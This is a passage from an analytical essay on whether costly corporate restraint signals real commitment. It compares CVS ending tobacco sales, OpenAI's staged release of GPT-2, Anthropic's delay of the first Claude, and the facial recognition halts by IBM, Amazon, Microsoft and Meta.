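Other studies disagree about whether investors punish early recalls. Across 296 recalls in several industries, the company's strategy made no reliable difference to its share price. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* covers 29 recalls by Chinese listed companies between 2002 and 2008 and reports significant losses after recalls in general. But investors in China have reacted worse to passive recalls than to proactive ones.

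The period over which researchers measure returns may also matter. Texas A&M (2017) described work by Venkatesh Shankar and Yan Liu, who found that starting a recall voluntarily reduced the damage to shareholders' long-run returns. A voluntary recall isn't necessarily proactive, since a company can act without an order after dozens of people have been hurt. But investors may well punish a recall in the first few days and appreciate it later. It is also possible that companies that recall voluntarily are better run and would have recovered faster anyway.

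All these samples leave out companies that found a defect and kept quiet. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out that managers may suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects. A manager may therefore hide a defect even when a recall would be good for the company, so the absence of a recall does not prove that a product is safe.

### How customers react to recalls

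Customers seem to give companies more credit for acting early than investors do. In an experiment published in 1994, George Siomkos and Gary Kurzbard asked people to judge companies that had sold a harmful product. They varied the company's reputation, its press coverage and its response, which ranged from denying the problem, to recalling the product under orders, to recalling it voluntarily or going further. People thought the product was less dangerous and were more willing to buy from the company again when it had at least recalled the product voluntarily. Nizar Souiden and Frank Pons later found that a voluntary recall improved a carmaker's image, while denying the need for a recall damaged it.

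Researchers in such experiments tell participants whether the recall was voluntary, but real customers mostly have to take the company's word for it. In the United States, nearly all recalls of household goods are officially voluntary, although the law requires companies to report dangerous defects and the regulator often negotiates the terms. A company that recalls a heater the day before it expects an order can therefore call the recall voluntary, just as a company under no pressure can.

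If customers reward companies for recalls labelled "voluntary", every company has a reason to act before the regulator does. Dangerous products then leave the shops sooner, but a voluntary recall becomes weaker evidence that the company cares about its customers.

### What CVS gave up, and what it hoped to gain

CVS stopped selling tobacco even though it had no defect to fix and no reason to expect an order to stop. Cigarettes were legal and already widely known to be deadly. Because the decision revealed nothing new about the product, observers could focus on the company's reasons.

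On 5 February 2014 CVS Caremark, as CVS was then called, announced that its more than 7,600 shops would stop selling tobacco by 1 October. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue. According to Chain Store Age, about $1.5 billion of this came from tobacco and the rest from other things smokers bought. The company estimated the lost profit at 17 cents a share. With roughly 1.2 billion shares, that comes to about $200 million a year after tax, or a tenth of the lost revenue.

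CVS could easily afford to stop selling tobacco. Lincoln Daily News' *CVS to become first major U.S. drugstore to drop cigarettes* reported that analysts expected the company to earn $4.47 a share on revenue of $132.9 billion in 2014, so it was giving up about 4% of its profit and 1.5% of its sales. American cigarette sales had also fallen by 31.3% in ten years, and dollar stores had recently begun competing for what remained. If CVS's tobacco sales had declined at the same rate, they would have dropped from $1.5 billion to about $1 billion in another decade.

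CVS had more to gain from ending tobacco sales than most shops because it also managed prescription drug benefits for employers, insurers and government programmes, a business that brought in more revenue than its pharmacies. These clients pay for treatment when people get ill, so they want people to be healthier. The Associated Press, in *CVS Caremark plans to snuff out tobacco sales at stores nationally* (2014), described the exit as a way for CVS to brand itself as a health care company rather than a convenience store. PBS reported that CVS's chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, expected a "competitive advantage" in making deals with physicians.

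The chief executive, Larry Merlo, was just as open about this. He told investors in CVS Caremark's *Q4 2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014) that current and prospective clients had responded very favourably, and that the company had "near-term offsets" for the lost profit. The company left its 2014 profit forecast and five-year targets unchanged. He also mentioned on the call that the company's contracts to manage drug benefits for federal employees were up for renewal.

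Later that year CVS also began offering clients a plan under which patients could pay more for prescriptions from pharmacies that sold tobacco. Ending its own cigarette sales had given CVS a way to steer patients away from competitors that still sold them.

It is harder to say whether the exit paid for itself. CVS lost roughly $330 million a year in pre-tax profit. To replace that at the 4.6% operating margin the benefits business earned in late 2013, CVS would have needed about $7 billion in extra annual revenue from that business, a 9% increase. A year later, the business's quarterly revenue had risen nearly 22% to $23.9 billion, an annualized increase of about $17 billion. The exit would therefore have paid for itself if it had caused about two-fifths of that growth.

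That seems a lot to attribute to ending cigarette sales. *CVS 4Q earnings boosted by Medicaid growth, specialty drugs*, an Associated Press account in KFF Health News, credited demand for expensive specialty drugs. But Drug Store News reported that the damage to the stores was slightly less than CVS had expected. Some of the benefit may also have come from clients who would otherwise have left, which outsiders can't observe even in a case this well documented.

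### Did people smoke less?

CVS made mixed predictions about the effect on smoking. In its announcement, Brennan said that ending sales would make "a significant difference" to the illnesses tobacco causes. But Healio's *CVS decision to stop cigarette sales likely led to more quit attempts* (2020) quotes him and a co-author saying at the time that it "may not lead many people to stop smoking" unless other retailers followed. The tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz (2014), in *CVS pharamacies end the sale of cigarettes*, thought this too pessimistic because former smokers would no longer see cigarettes whenever they collected a prescription.

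The most optimistic evidence comes from *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017). CVS paid for the study, and all the researchers worked there at the time. They followed 8,952 households that recorded their shopping. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them for at least six months than households that had never bought them there. But only 185 households were in this group, and they were mostly light buyers. Households that had bought cigarettes at both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop.

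Light buyers often go months without buying cigarettes, so Polinski and colleagues also compared the results with the previous year's. Among CVS-only households, 17% stopped buying in that year and 27% did after CVS stopped selling tobacco. Among the other households, the figure was 12% both times. This is a better test, but the 27% represents just 25 households.

They also compared 13 states where CVS was a large retailer with three where it had no shops, and estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, a fall of about 1%, or about five packs per smoker. Purchases in the 13 states appeared to jump by about half a pack per smoker per month when CVS stopped selling tobacco, then declined steadily relative to the other three. The estimate included the decline but left out the jump because it wasn't statistically significant, which is a questionable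 choice. Including the jump would cut the estimated reduction from about five packs per smoker to about one. A second analysis of 26 states showed no such jump, so the larger figure could still be right.

*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (Ali et al., 2020), a study by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found a smaller change. It compared smokers in counties with many CVS stores to smokers in counties with none. In the two years after CVS stopped selling tobacco, attempts to quit rose by 2.21% more in the counties with many stores. The effect was larger in cities and undetectable in rural areas, and the share of smokers who smoked every day did not change.

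*Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy policy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022) found no significant effect on the number of cigarettes smoked by daily smokers, who averaged 14 a day. People who smoked only on some days cut down by about 29% in the cities where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies, relative to cities without a CVS. They had averaged four cigarettes on the days they smoked, so this is a reduction of about one. The pattern makes sense, because occasional smokers are more likely to buy cigarettes on impulse when they see them at the till. But only about 170 of the occasional smokers in the survey lived in cities without a CVS, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

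The exit probably reduced smoking a little. All pharmacies together had sold less than 5% of American cigarettes in 2009, and Drug Store News reported that CVS's former tobacco sales had largely moved to convenience stores and petrol stations. A company can drop an entire product line and prevent only a small part of the harm if its customers can buy the same product nearby.

### Why a profitable exit can last

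CVS had removed tobacco from its shelves by 3 September 2014, almost a month early, and renamed itself CVS Health the same day (Fortune, *CVS stakes its claim in the healthcare market with new name change*, 2014). Its shops still sold no tobacco ten years later.

No law prevented CVS from selling cigarettes again, and it could have restocked them within weeks. But the decision was hard to reverse because a company called CVS Health, selling its services to people who pay for cancer treatment, would look ridiculous if it went back to selling cigarettes.

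The payoff model helps explain why an exit like this can outlast one motivated by concern about harm. Suppose that giving up tobacco costs a company $200 million a year. An indifferent firm that gains $250 million a year in new business from the exit will stay out, because it is $50 million better off. A committed firm that gains only $120 million, but values the avoided harm at $100 million, will also stay out, at a net cost to its shareholders of $80 million a year. If each firm's gain in new business then falls by $30 million, the indifferent firm is still $20 million better off and stays out. The committed firm's total benefit, including the value it places on avoided harm, falls to $190 million, which is less than the $200 million cost, so it starts selling tobacco again.

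The indifferent firm's exit also prevents just as much smoking while it lasts, so a public health official should be pleased with a profitable exit. But it would be a mistake to expect the same company to give up its next harmful product if keeping it were more profitable.

Comparing CVS with its competitors is a rough check on its motives. If dropping tobacco had been plainly profitable for any pharmacy chain, the others should have done it too. By 2017 CVS was still the only one of the five largest chains that did not sell tobacco, according to *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*. This may mean that CVS cared more about its customers' health than its competitors did. But CVS also had more to gain. Walgreens, its main rival, had sold its own drug benefits business in 2011, and the second chain to drop tobacco would have attracted much less attention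 than the first.

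## GPT-2 in 2019 and the first Claude in 2022: models held back early

Outsiders have to guess what OpenAI gave up when it withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and what Anthropic gave up when it held back the first Claude in 2022. CVS had sold cigarettes for decades, so it could estimate to the cent what giving them up would cost each shareholder. These companies, the first to hold back language models, had no such sales. OpenAI had no product at the time, and Anthropic was about a year old. Much of what outsiders know about the two decisions comes from what the companies said afterwards.

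### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and it could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released a technical paper and a version about 8% of the size, but not the training data or training code.

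OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. AI researchers usually published their models at the time, so the decision to withhold it caused a stir. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it had chosen correctly. It acknowledged that other groups could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

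OpenAI set no schedule that February and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review recounts, it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. A version with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI could therefore have released the full model early without breaking any promise it made in February.

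OpenAI did let outsiders examine the danger. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes agreements that gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. In a Cornell study cited in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

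OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. Solaiman and colleagues had looked mainly in public forums, where they found people discussing misuse but hardly anyone with the skill to attempt it. They acknowledged that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals well. They also thought that media attention after the February announcement had prompted much of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning may therefore have attracted some of the interest it was worried about.

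The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle whether the delay was necessary, since there would have been little misuse of the full model before November if it was harmless or if withholding it worked. The years since then are more informative. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that anyone can now train a model of that class for about $20 and that much larger ones are freely available. The post links to an essay in which Jack Clark, who helped make the decision at OpenAI, compares forecasting AI risks to trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

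By November, OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but this defence was not ready by the company's own August estimate that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. At 95% accuracy, a website that checked a million posts by real people would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%.

By August, however, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer achieve much. OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release plan anyway to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

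### Was it publicity, and what did it cost?

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many academics who worked on language thought OpenAI had withheld the model to attract attention. Howard disagreed in part, writing that the method was not new but that showing something can be done is often the most important step. EFF, the digital rights group, thought OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

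The charge is that OpenAI exaggerated both how good the model was and how dangerous it was. The first accusation does not hold up well, because a company with a mediocre model would not have lent it to four groups of outside researchers and then published it for everyone to test. The second is harder to dismiss. By November, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) could treat the danger as a joke. But OpenAI had said in February that it was unsure, and the press coverage was more alarming than the announcement.

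Whatever the motive, the delay cost OpenAI little money. It was a non-profit when it announced GPT-2 and didn't sell access to a language model until 2020, so it lost no sales. The withheld model wasn't worth much either. Howard estimated from rental prices that another group could train one like it in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He pointed out that this would deter a hobbyist but not a government with a disinformation budget.

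Most of the cost was probably staff time. Nine of the people who wrote the final report on the release worked at OpenAI. If each spent half their time on it over the nine months, at an assumed $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total is about $1 million. OpenAI also lost some goodwill among academics, which is harder to price.

The possible benefits were much larger. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, during the staged release. Suppose the deal was worth $100 million to OpenAI after subtracting what it gave Microsoft in return. If the attention GPT-2 received made the deal even one percentage point more likely, it would have covered the cost of the delay. There is no evidence that the attention had this effect, and the investors may have cared only about the research. But a firm indifferent to safety could easily have accepted a cost this low, so the delay is weak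 evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up profit.

It is better evidence of what the people involved believed. They took misuse seriously before most of their colleagues did, and they spent months studying it when they could have just released the model. Other developers copied them. The Allen Institute for AI and the start-up Hugging Face held back models of their own that year, and some researchers still recommended staged release in 2023, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper describes how Stability AI's attempt at staged release failed in 2022. Twelve days after the company first offered access to its image generator, someone leaked the model's weights, the file of learned numbers needed to run it.

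### Anthropic keeps Claude in the laboratory

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic had not announced in 2022 that it was withholding a chatbot. It published this explanation on 8 March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and days before Claude's public launch.

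There is some evidence from the time that Anthropic had a working model to hold back. In April 2022, its researchers published a paper about a conversational assistant they had trained, including results. We therefore don't have to rely on the company's later word that the model existed, though we mostly do for its reason for keeping the model private.

Dario Amodei gave a fuller account in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the host says that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing, and asks for examples of how the mission affected the company's products. Amodei cited the delay as one example, saying that Anthropic had held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted to start a race. He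 said that Anthropic had arguably passed up the chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment", with "real commercial consequences".

Part of this account matches the 2023 statement, which also said that Anthropic didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But the 2023 statement didn't mention the length of the delay or a commercial sacrifice. The six months are also hard to match to known dates. At least nine months passed between the spring of 2022 and the launch in March 2023, while *Timeline of Anthropic* reports that selected partners were using Claude by late 2022. Amodei may have been counting to that earlier date, or leaving out the time that any company needs to prepare a product. Nobody outside Anthropic knows when it would have launched Claude without safety concerns.

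How much a delay reveals about a company's values depends on the cost the company expected when it decided. The commercial consequences of holding back Claude were harder to see in 2022 than they are now. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect its success. Suppose Anthropic's managers thought in the summer of 2022 that an early launch had a 5% chance of bringing in an extra $1 billion of profit. The expected cost of waiting would then have been $50 million. After ChatGPT succeeded, the same decision would have looked like a $1 billion sacrifice, even though Anthropic had not knowingly given up that much.

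Anthropic's founders may have expected more revenue from language models than most people did. Amodei told the same audience that in 2019 he and his colleagues were predicting that the models would earn billions of dollars within five years. If they believed this, they knew that waiting risked something valuable. But Anthropic could afford to wait. According to Cliffipedia, a copy of Wikipedia, it had announced $580 million in new funding in April 2022. It could also use the model in its own research in the meantime.

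A firm that cared only about profit might have waited too. Google kept its own capable chatbot, LaMDA, from general release in 2022. That December, its executives told staff that Google had to move more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation. This motive explains Anthropic's delay less well, since Anthropic had no search engine to protect. Still, Google's case shows that a company didn't need a safety mission to hold back a chatbot in 2022.

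### CSET's comparison

In October 2023 CSET used Anthropic's delay as an example of a costly signal from a private company and contrasted it with OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the tests it had undergone. Researchers liked the card, but CSET thought it did less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had rushed to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews. Critics had also attacked OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, and how easily users got around its safeguards.

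Anthropic, by contrast, had waited until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper presented this as a willingness to forgo revenue in order to avoid setting off a similar rush and to encourage better industry norms.

Despite this contrast, both companies kept a finished model from the public for more than half a year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent the following months testing and adjusting it, and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude. The main difference was that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime. A comparison that began in 2019 would also have to include GPT-2, which OpenAI held back.

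ChatGPT set off the rush anyway, so Anthropic's restraint postponed it by a few months at best. When Anthropic did launch, it may not have been following other companies. One reader who commented on a forum copy of its statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, took the remark about a smaller gap to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of what the public could use.

CSET classified the revenue that Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. But the sender of an installment-cost signal pays after sending it and is bound to keep paying, as with Quek's nuclear base. Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time. And outsiders first heard its explanation when the delay was almost over, so Anthropic had already incurred nearly all of the cost.

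That makes it a sunk cost. Sunk costs can have lasting effects, and this one may have hurt Anthropic for years because ChatGPT, not Claude, became a household name. The paper also described the cost as one the company could not offset over time, but even this is doubtful. A reputation for restraint can attract staff and cautious business customers, and Amodei was still using this delay to support that reputation two years later.

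The label matters because a regulator can expect a company bound to installment costs to keep bearing them, whereas a sunk cost shows only what the company was once willing to lose. Even installment costs would offer only limited reassurance, since Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive government could feign restraint until it is ahead, and that warning applies to both kinds of cost.

### Altman's complaint about the paper

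One of the paper's three authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. She had been at CSET since its founding, as ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* notes, so writing such a paper was part of her ordinary work. The paper's intended readers were policymakers, and it discussed OpenAI and Anthropic in only part of one of its three case studies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still objected. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that he had reprimanded Toner and told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. According to the newspaper, senior people at OpenAI then discussed whether to remove her from the board.

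On 17 November the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. He was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. She said in 2024 that after the paper appeared, Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. The paper was not the only cause of the crisis. Toner also complained that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, even a director could not have told an outsider beforehand whether OpenAI was holding its chatbot back.

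The quarrel is evidence that a company can benefit from a halt. Altman believed that an unfavourable comparison with a rival could damage OpenAI while a regulator was deciding how to treat it. If he was right, a favourable comparison was worth something to Anthropic, and any company that understood this had a reason to hold back a model whether or not it cared about safety. The evidence is limited because Altman's email stressed who had made the criticism, and he might have ignored the same passage from an author with no connection to OpenAI.

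### What the delays predicted

Someone who concluded in 2019 that OpenAI would keep withholding its models would have been right in a narrow sense. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and it released no new large language model with public weights until August 2025. But from 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 over the internet, and keeping the weights private became part of how it made money. OpenAI said that this also helped it stop misuse, which is plausible. Even so, the practice of withholding weights lasted because it became profitable, as may also be true of CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco.

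Someone who had instead inferred that OpenAI would study each new system at length before releasing it to the public would have been right about GPT-4. But OpenAI studied ChatGPT, which had by far the greater effect on the industry, less before release, presumably because other companies' products already used the underlying model.

Anthropic's delay did not reliably predict its later position in the AI race. Some early supporters had understood that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and presented the largest version as better than its rivals on most common tests. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic had not promised to stay behind and had argued that safety research required large models, so the release did not break a promise. But anyone who had read the delay as a policy was wrong within a year. Anthropic did withhold a finished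 model again in 2026, when it was a far larger company facing a more obvious danger.

Such predictions are difficult partly because a company's people change, as Patell and Guest warn about governments. Of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark left to help found Anthropic, and Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever had also left by the end of 2024. If the 2019 delay was evidence of anyone's values, they were largely those of people who later left OpenAI.

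Some of the same people decided to hold back GPT-2 and then Claude, so the two cases are not independent evidence. The second decision may show only that these people were consistent, which would be mildly encouraging about them but weak evidence about AI companies in general.

Two cases would prove little even if they were independent. If only half of the companies that hold back an early model later show restraint when more is at stake, two chosen at random would both show it a quarter of the time. These two were not chosen at random, because a company that holds back a model and never mentions it does not become a case study. Both companies were also very young and had little revenue, so neither delay can show what a company will do when a product already brings in money and customers are asking for more of it.

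## Facial recognition: IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta step back, 2020 to 2021

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from facial recognition within one week in June 2020, while Americans were protesting police violence. Meta, Facebook's parent company, followed in November 2021. Unlike OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2022, these were large, established companies with many products to sell. Several years have passed, so outsiders can compare the exact terms of each halt with what the company did later.

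Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template or faceprint, and measures how closely that template matches others. A phone that unlocks by face compares its user with one stored template, while police usually compare a photograph of an unknown person with thousands or millions of others. Civil liberties groups object mainly to these larger searches, because they cover people who never agreed to be included and sometimes identify the wrong person.

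### What the companies announced

Pressure had been building before a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020. In audits published in 2018 and 2019, the researchers Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji tested how well commercial software could tell a person's sex from a photograph. For darker-skinned women, IBM's software was wrong about 35% of the time, Amazon's 31% and Microsoft's 21%. All three were wrong less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. But Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits this research with helping to expose the bias, and describes years of pressure on Amazon from campaigners and investors.

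IBM moved first, on 8 June 2020. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and that the company opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (quoted in Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). IBM also told The Verge that it would no longer develop or research the technology (Peters, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, 2020).

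Two days later, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for one year. It exempted organisations using the service to find missing children and victims of trafficking, and said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules (Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*). The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties group, had campaigned against sales of Rekognition to police since revealing them two years earlier. Other campaigners were less impressed by the moratorium and called it a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

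The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", and that it had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police* reported that Microsoft also promised to tighten its reviews of any customer that wanted to use the technology on a large scale.

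Meta halted a system that it used on its own users. Since 2010 Facebook had recognised people in photographs and suggested their names as tags. On 2 November 2021 Meta said that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. AP's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete more than 1 billion faces* reported that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Jerome Pesenti, the company's head of AI, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. But SiliconANGLE's *Following growing concern, Meta will shut down its face recognition system* (2021) reported that he proposed limiting the technology to "a narrow set of use cases", so he was not proposing to give it up.

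| Company | What it stopped | What it could still do | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Selling "general purpose" facial recognition | Build specialised systems | Nothing stated |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition | Sell it to everyone else | The end of one year; from May 2021, nothing stated |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Sell to businesses and foreign police | A national law grounded in human rights |
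| Meta | Recognising people in photos and videos on Facebook | Use it for a few purposes, and in other products | Nothing stated |

### What the companies gave up

None of the companies published its revenue from facial recognition, but the June halts appear to have cost them very little. CNBC reported at the time, citing a person familiar with the matter, that IBM's facial recognition business did not bring in significant revenue. Krishna had become chief executive two months earlier and was focusing the company on cloud computing and AI, so he might have dropped a minor product anyway.

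Amazon's best-known police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which paid about $700 to load its first large batch of mugshots and then about $7 a month, the Washington Post reported in 2019. If 1,000 police departments had each paid 100 times that monthly fee, Amazon would have earned $8.4 million a year, or about 0.02% of its cloud business's $45 billion revenue in 2020. Even a little favourable publicity could make up for losing that much.

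Amazon may have had more at stake than the fees, because it sold cloud computing to many government agencies and might have worried about offending them. That worry would help explain why it resisted the ACLU for two years. But the moratorium was narrow enough to limit any offence. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, kept its partnerships with more than a thousand police departments.

Microsoft gave up future sales but no current revenue. Better evidence of its values comes from before the protests. In April 2019 Smith said that Microsoft had refused to supply facial recognition for the cars and body cameras of a California police force, because the software would have led officers to stop too many innocent women and members of minorities. He did not name the force, so outsiders had to take his word for it. But emails that the ACLU published a week after Microsoft's pledge showed that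 the company had tried to sell facial recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

The police could still get facial recognition from other companies after the halts, just as CVS's customers could buy cigarettes at petrol stations after CVS stopped selling them. The New York Times reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview AI, which collects photographs from the internet, in the year before January 2020. In Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*, Smith argues that Congress has to act because if responsible companies leave the market to those "not prepared to take a stand", the people they want to protect may be no better off.

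Meta's loss is the hardest to estimate, because Facebook did not charge for tagging. The third of its daily users who used the feature numbered more than 600 million, and some of them presumably spent more time on the site because of it. Some blind users also lost a useful service, because Facebook's automatic photo descriptions would no longer name the people pictured. But Meta had much more to gain from a halt than the other three companies did.

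### The Illinois law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. The law requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. People can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that they can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

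These sums grow quickly when a company has many users. A class action against Facebook over photo tagging covered about 7 million people, so at $1,000 each the company risked losing about $7 billion. It settled for $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2021. Texas, which has a similar law that only the state can enforce, sued three months after Facebook shut down its facial recognition system. Meta settled that case for $1.4 billion in 2024.

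Closing the system stopped new violations, though it could not undo past ones, as the Texas case shows. The benefit of halting, b in the payoff model, was therefore large even for a firm that cared nothing for its users' privacy. A second benefit was the chance to show good faith, which the blog post *Facebook is purging face recognition. Here’s why I don’t trust it* argues the company badly needed to do. Leaked documents about harm to Facebook's users had been in the news for weeks.

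Legal risk may not be the whole explanation. Facebook kept the system running for nine months after the settlement, and since 2019 it had asked new users to opt in, which presumably made further lawsuits harder to win. If Facebook had been concerned only about Illinois, it could have switched the feature off just there.

The law explains the June 2020 halts less well, because it exempts contractors working for state and local government. Amazon therefore faced much less risk under the act from selling Rekognition to an Illinois sheriff than Facebook did from tagging photographs. IBM had faced an Illinois lawsuit since January 2020, but it was about photographs from Flickr that the company had compiled for researchers. Plaintiffs sued Amazon and Microsoft over the same photographs that July, after both had announced their halts. The protests are a more likely cause of the June decisions than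 litigation.

### IBM's contract with the British government

In August 2023 The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates revealed that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric matching platform for the Home Office, Britain's ministry for policing and immigration. According to the contract notice, the platform would start with fingerprint matching, then add facial matching for immigration officials and finally for the police.

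Human rights groups accused IBM of breaking its word. IBM replied that it still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. It said the platform would help officials identify suspects from a database of fingerprints and photographs but could not take in video, which it would need to pick faces out of a crowd. IBM therefore did not regard it as a tool for mass surveillance.

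The reply is defensible if judged by Krishna's letter. A system built for one ministry is not a general-purpose product, and the letter opposed certain uses of facial recognition, not police use in itself. But the reply is hard to reconcile with IBM telling The Verge in 2020 that it would no longer develop the technology. Most headlines said that IBM was getting out of facial recognition, so people who had read only those had good reason to be surprised.

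The contract also affects any estimate of what IBM sacrificed. If its general-purpose software really earned little, one contract of the kind it had kept the right to sign may have been worth more than everything it gave up.

### Amazon's moratorium and the FBI

Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition was due to end in June 2021. That May, Amazon extended it indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021), which noted that the dangers of police use had not changed. The extension is somewhat better evidence of commitment than the original announcement, because the protests had died down, Congress had passed nothing, and Amazon could have let the moratorium lapse as planned. Still, Amazon gave up no more by keeping the moratorium than it had before, and ending it would have revived the campaign.

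Amazon's service terms describe the moratorium more narrowly than its announcement did. The announcement covered "police use" of the company's facial recognition technology. The terms cover only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations. Police can still use Rekognition to find objects and text in pictures.

This distinction mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that the Justice Department had disclosed an early-stage FBI project using Rekognition. The department said the software would search images and video for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information", a phrase that could easily include faces.

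Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium. It pointed out that Rekognition has many uses besides comparing faces, and said that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI breaking the rules. Amazon may well be right, but only it and the FBI could see which features the agency had switched on. When Amazon first announced the moratorium, by contrast, the Washington County sheriff's office confirmed that it was suspending use of the software.

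### Microsoft's terms become stricter

Of the four companies, only Microsoft clearly expanded its restrictions. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition service and explain what they wanted it for. It also withdrew features that guessed people's emotions, age and sex.

In May 2024 Microsoft extended the ban to OpenAI's models, some of which can interpret pictures, and which it sells access to through its Azure cloud service. Its new terms prohibited facial recognition with these models by or for American police departments. They also prohibited police anywhere in the world from using the models to identify people in real time with body cameras or dashboard cameras. The first version of the change appeared to bar American police from using the service for anything, which Microsoft said was a mistake.

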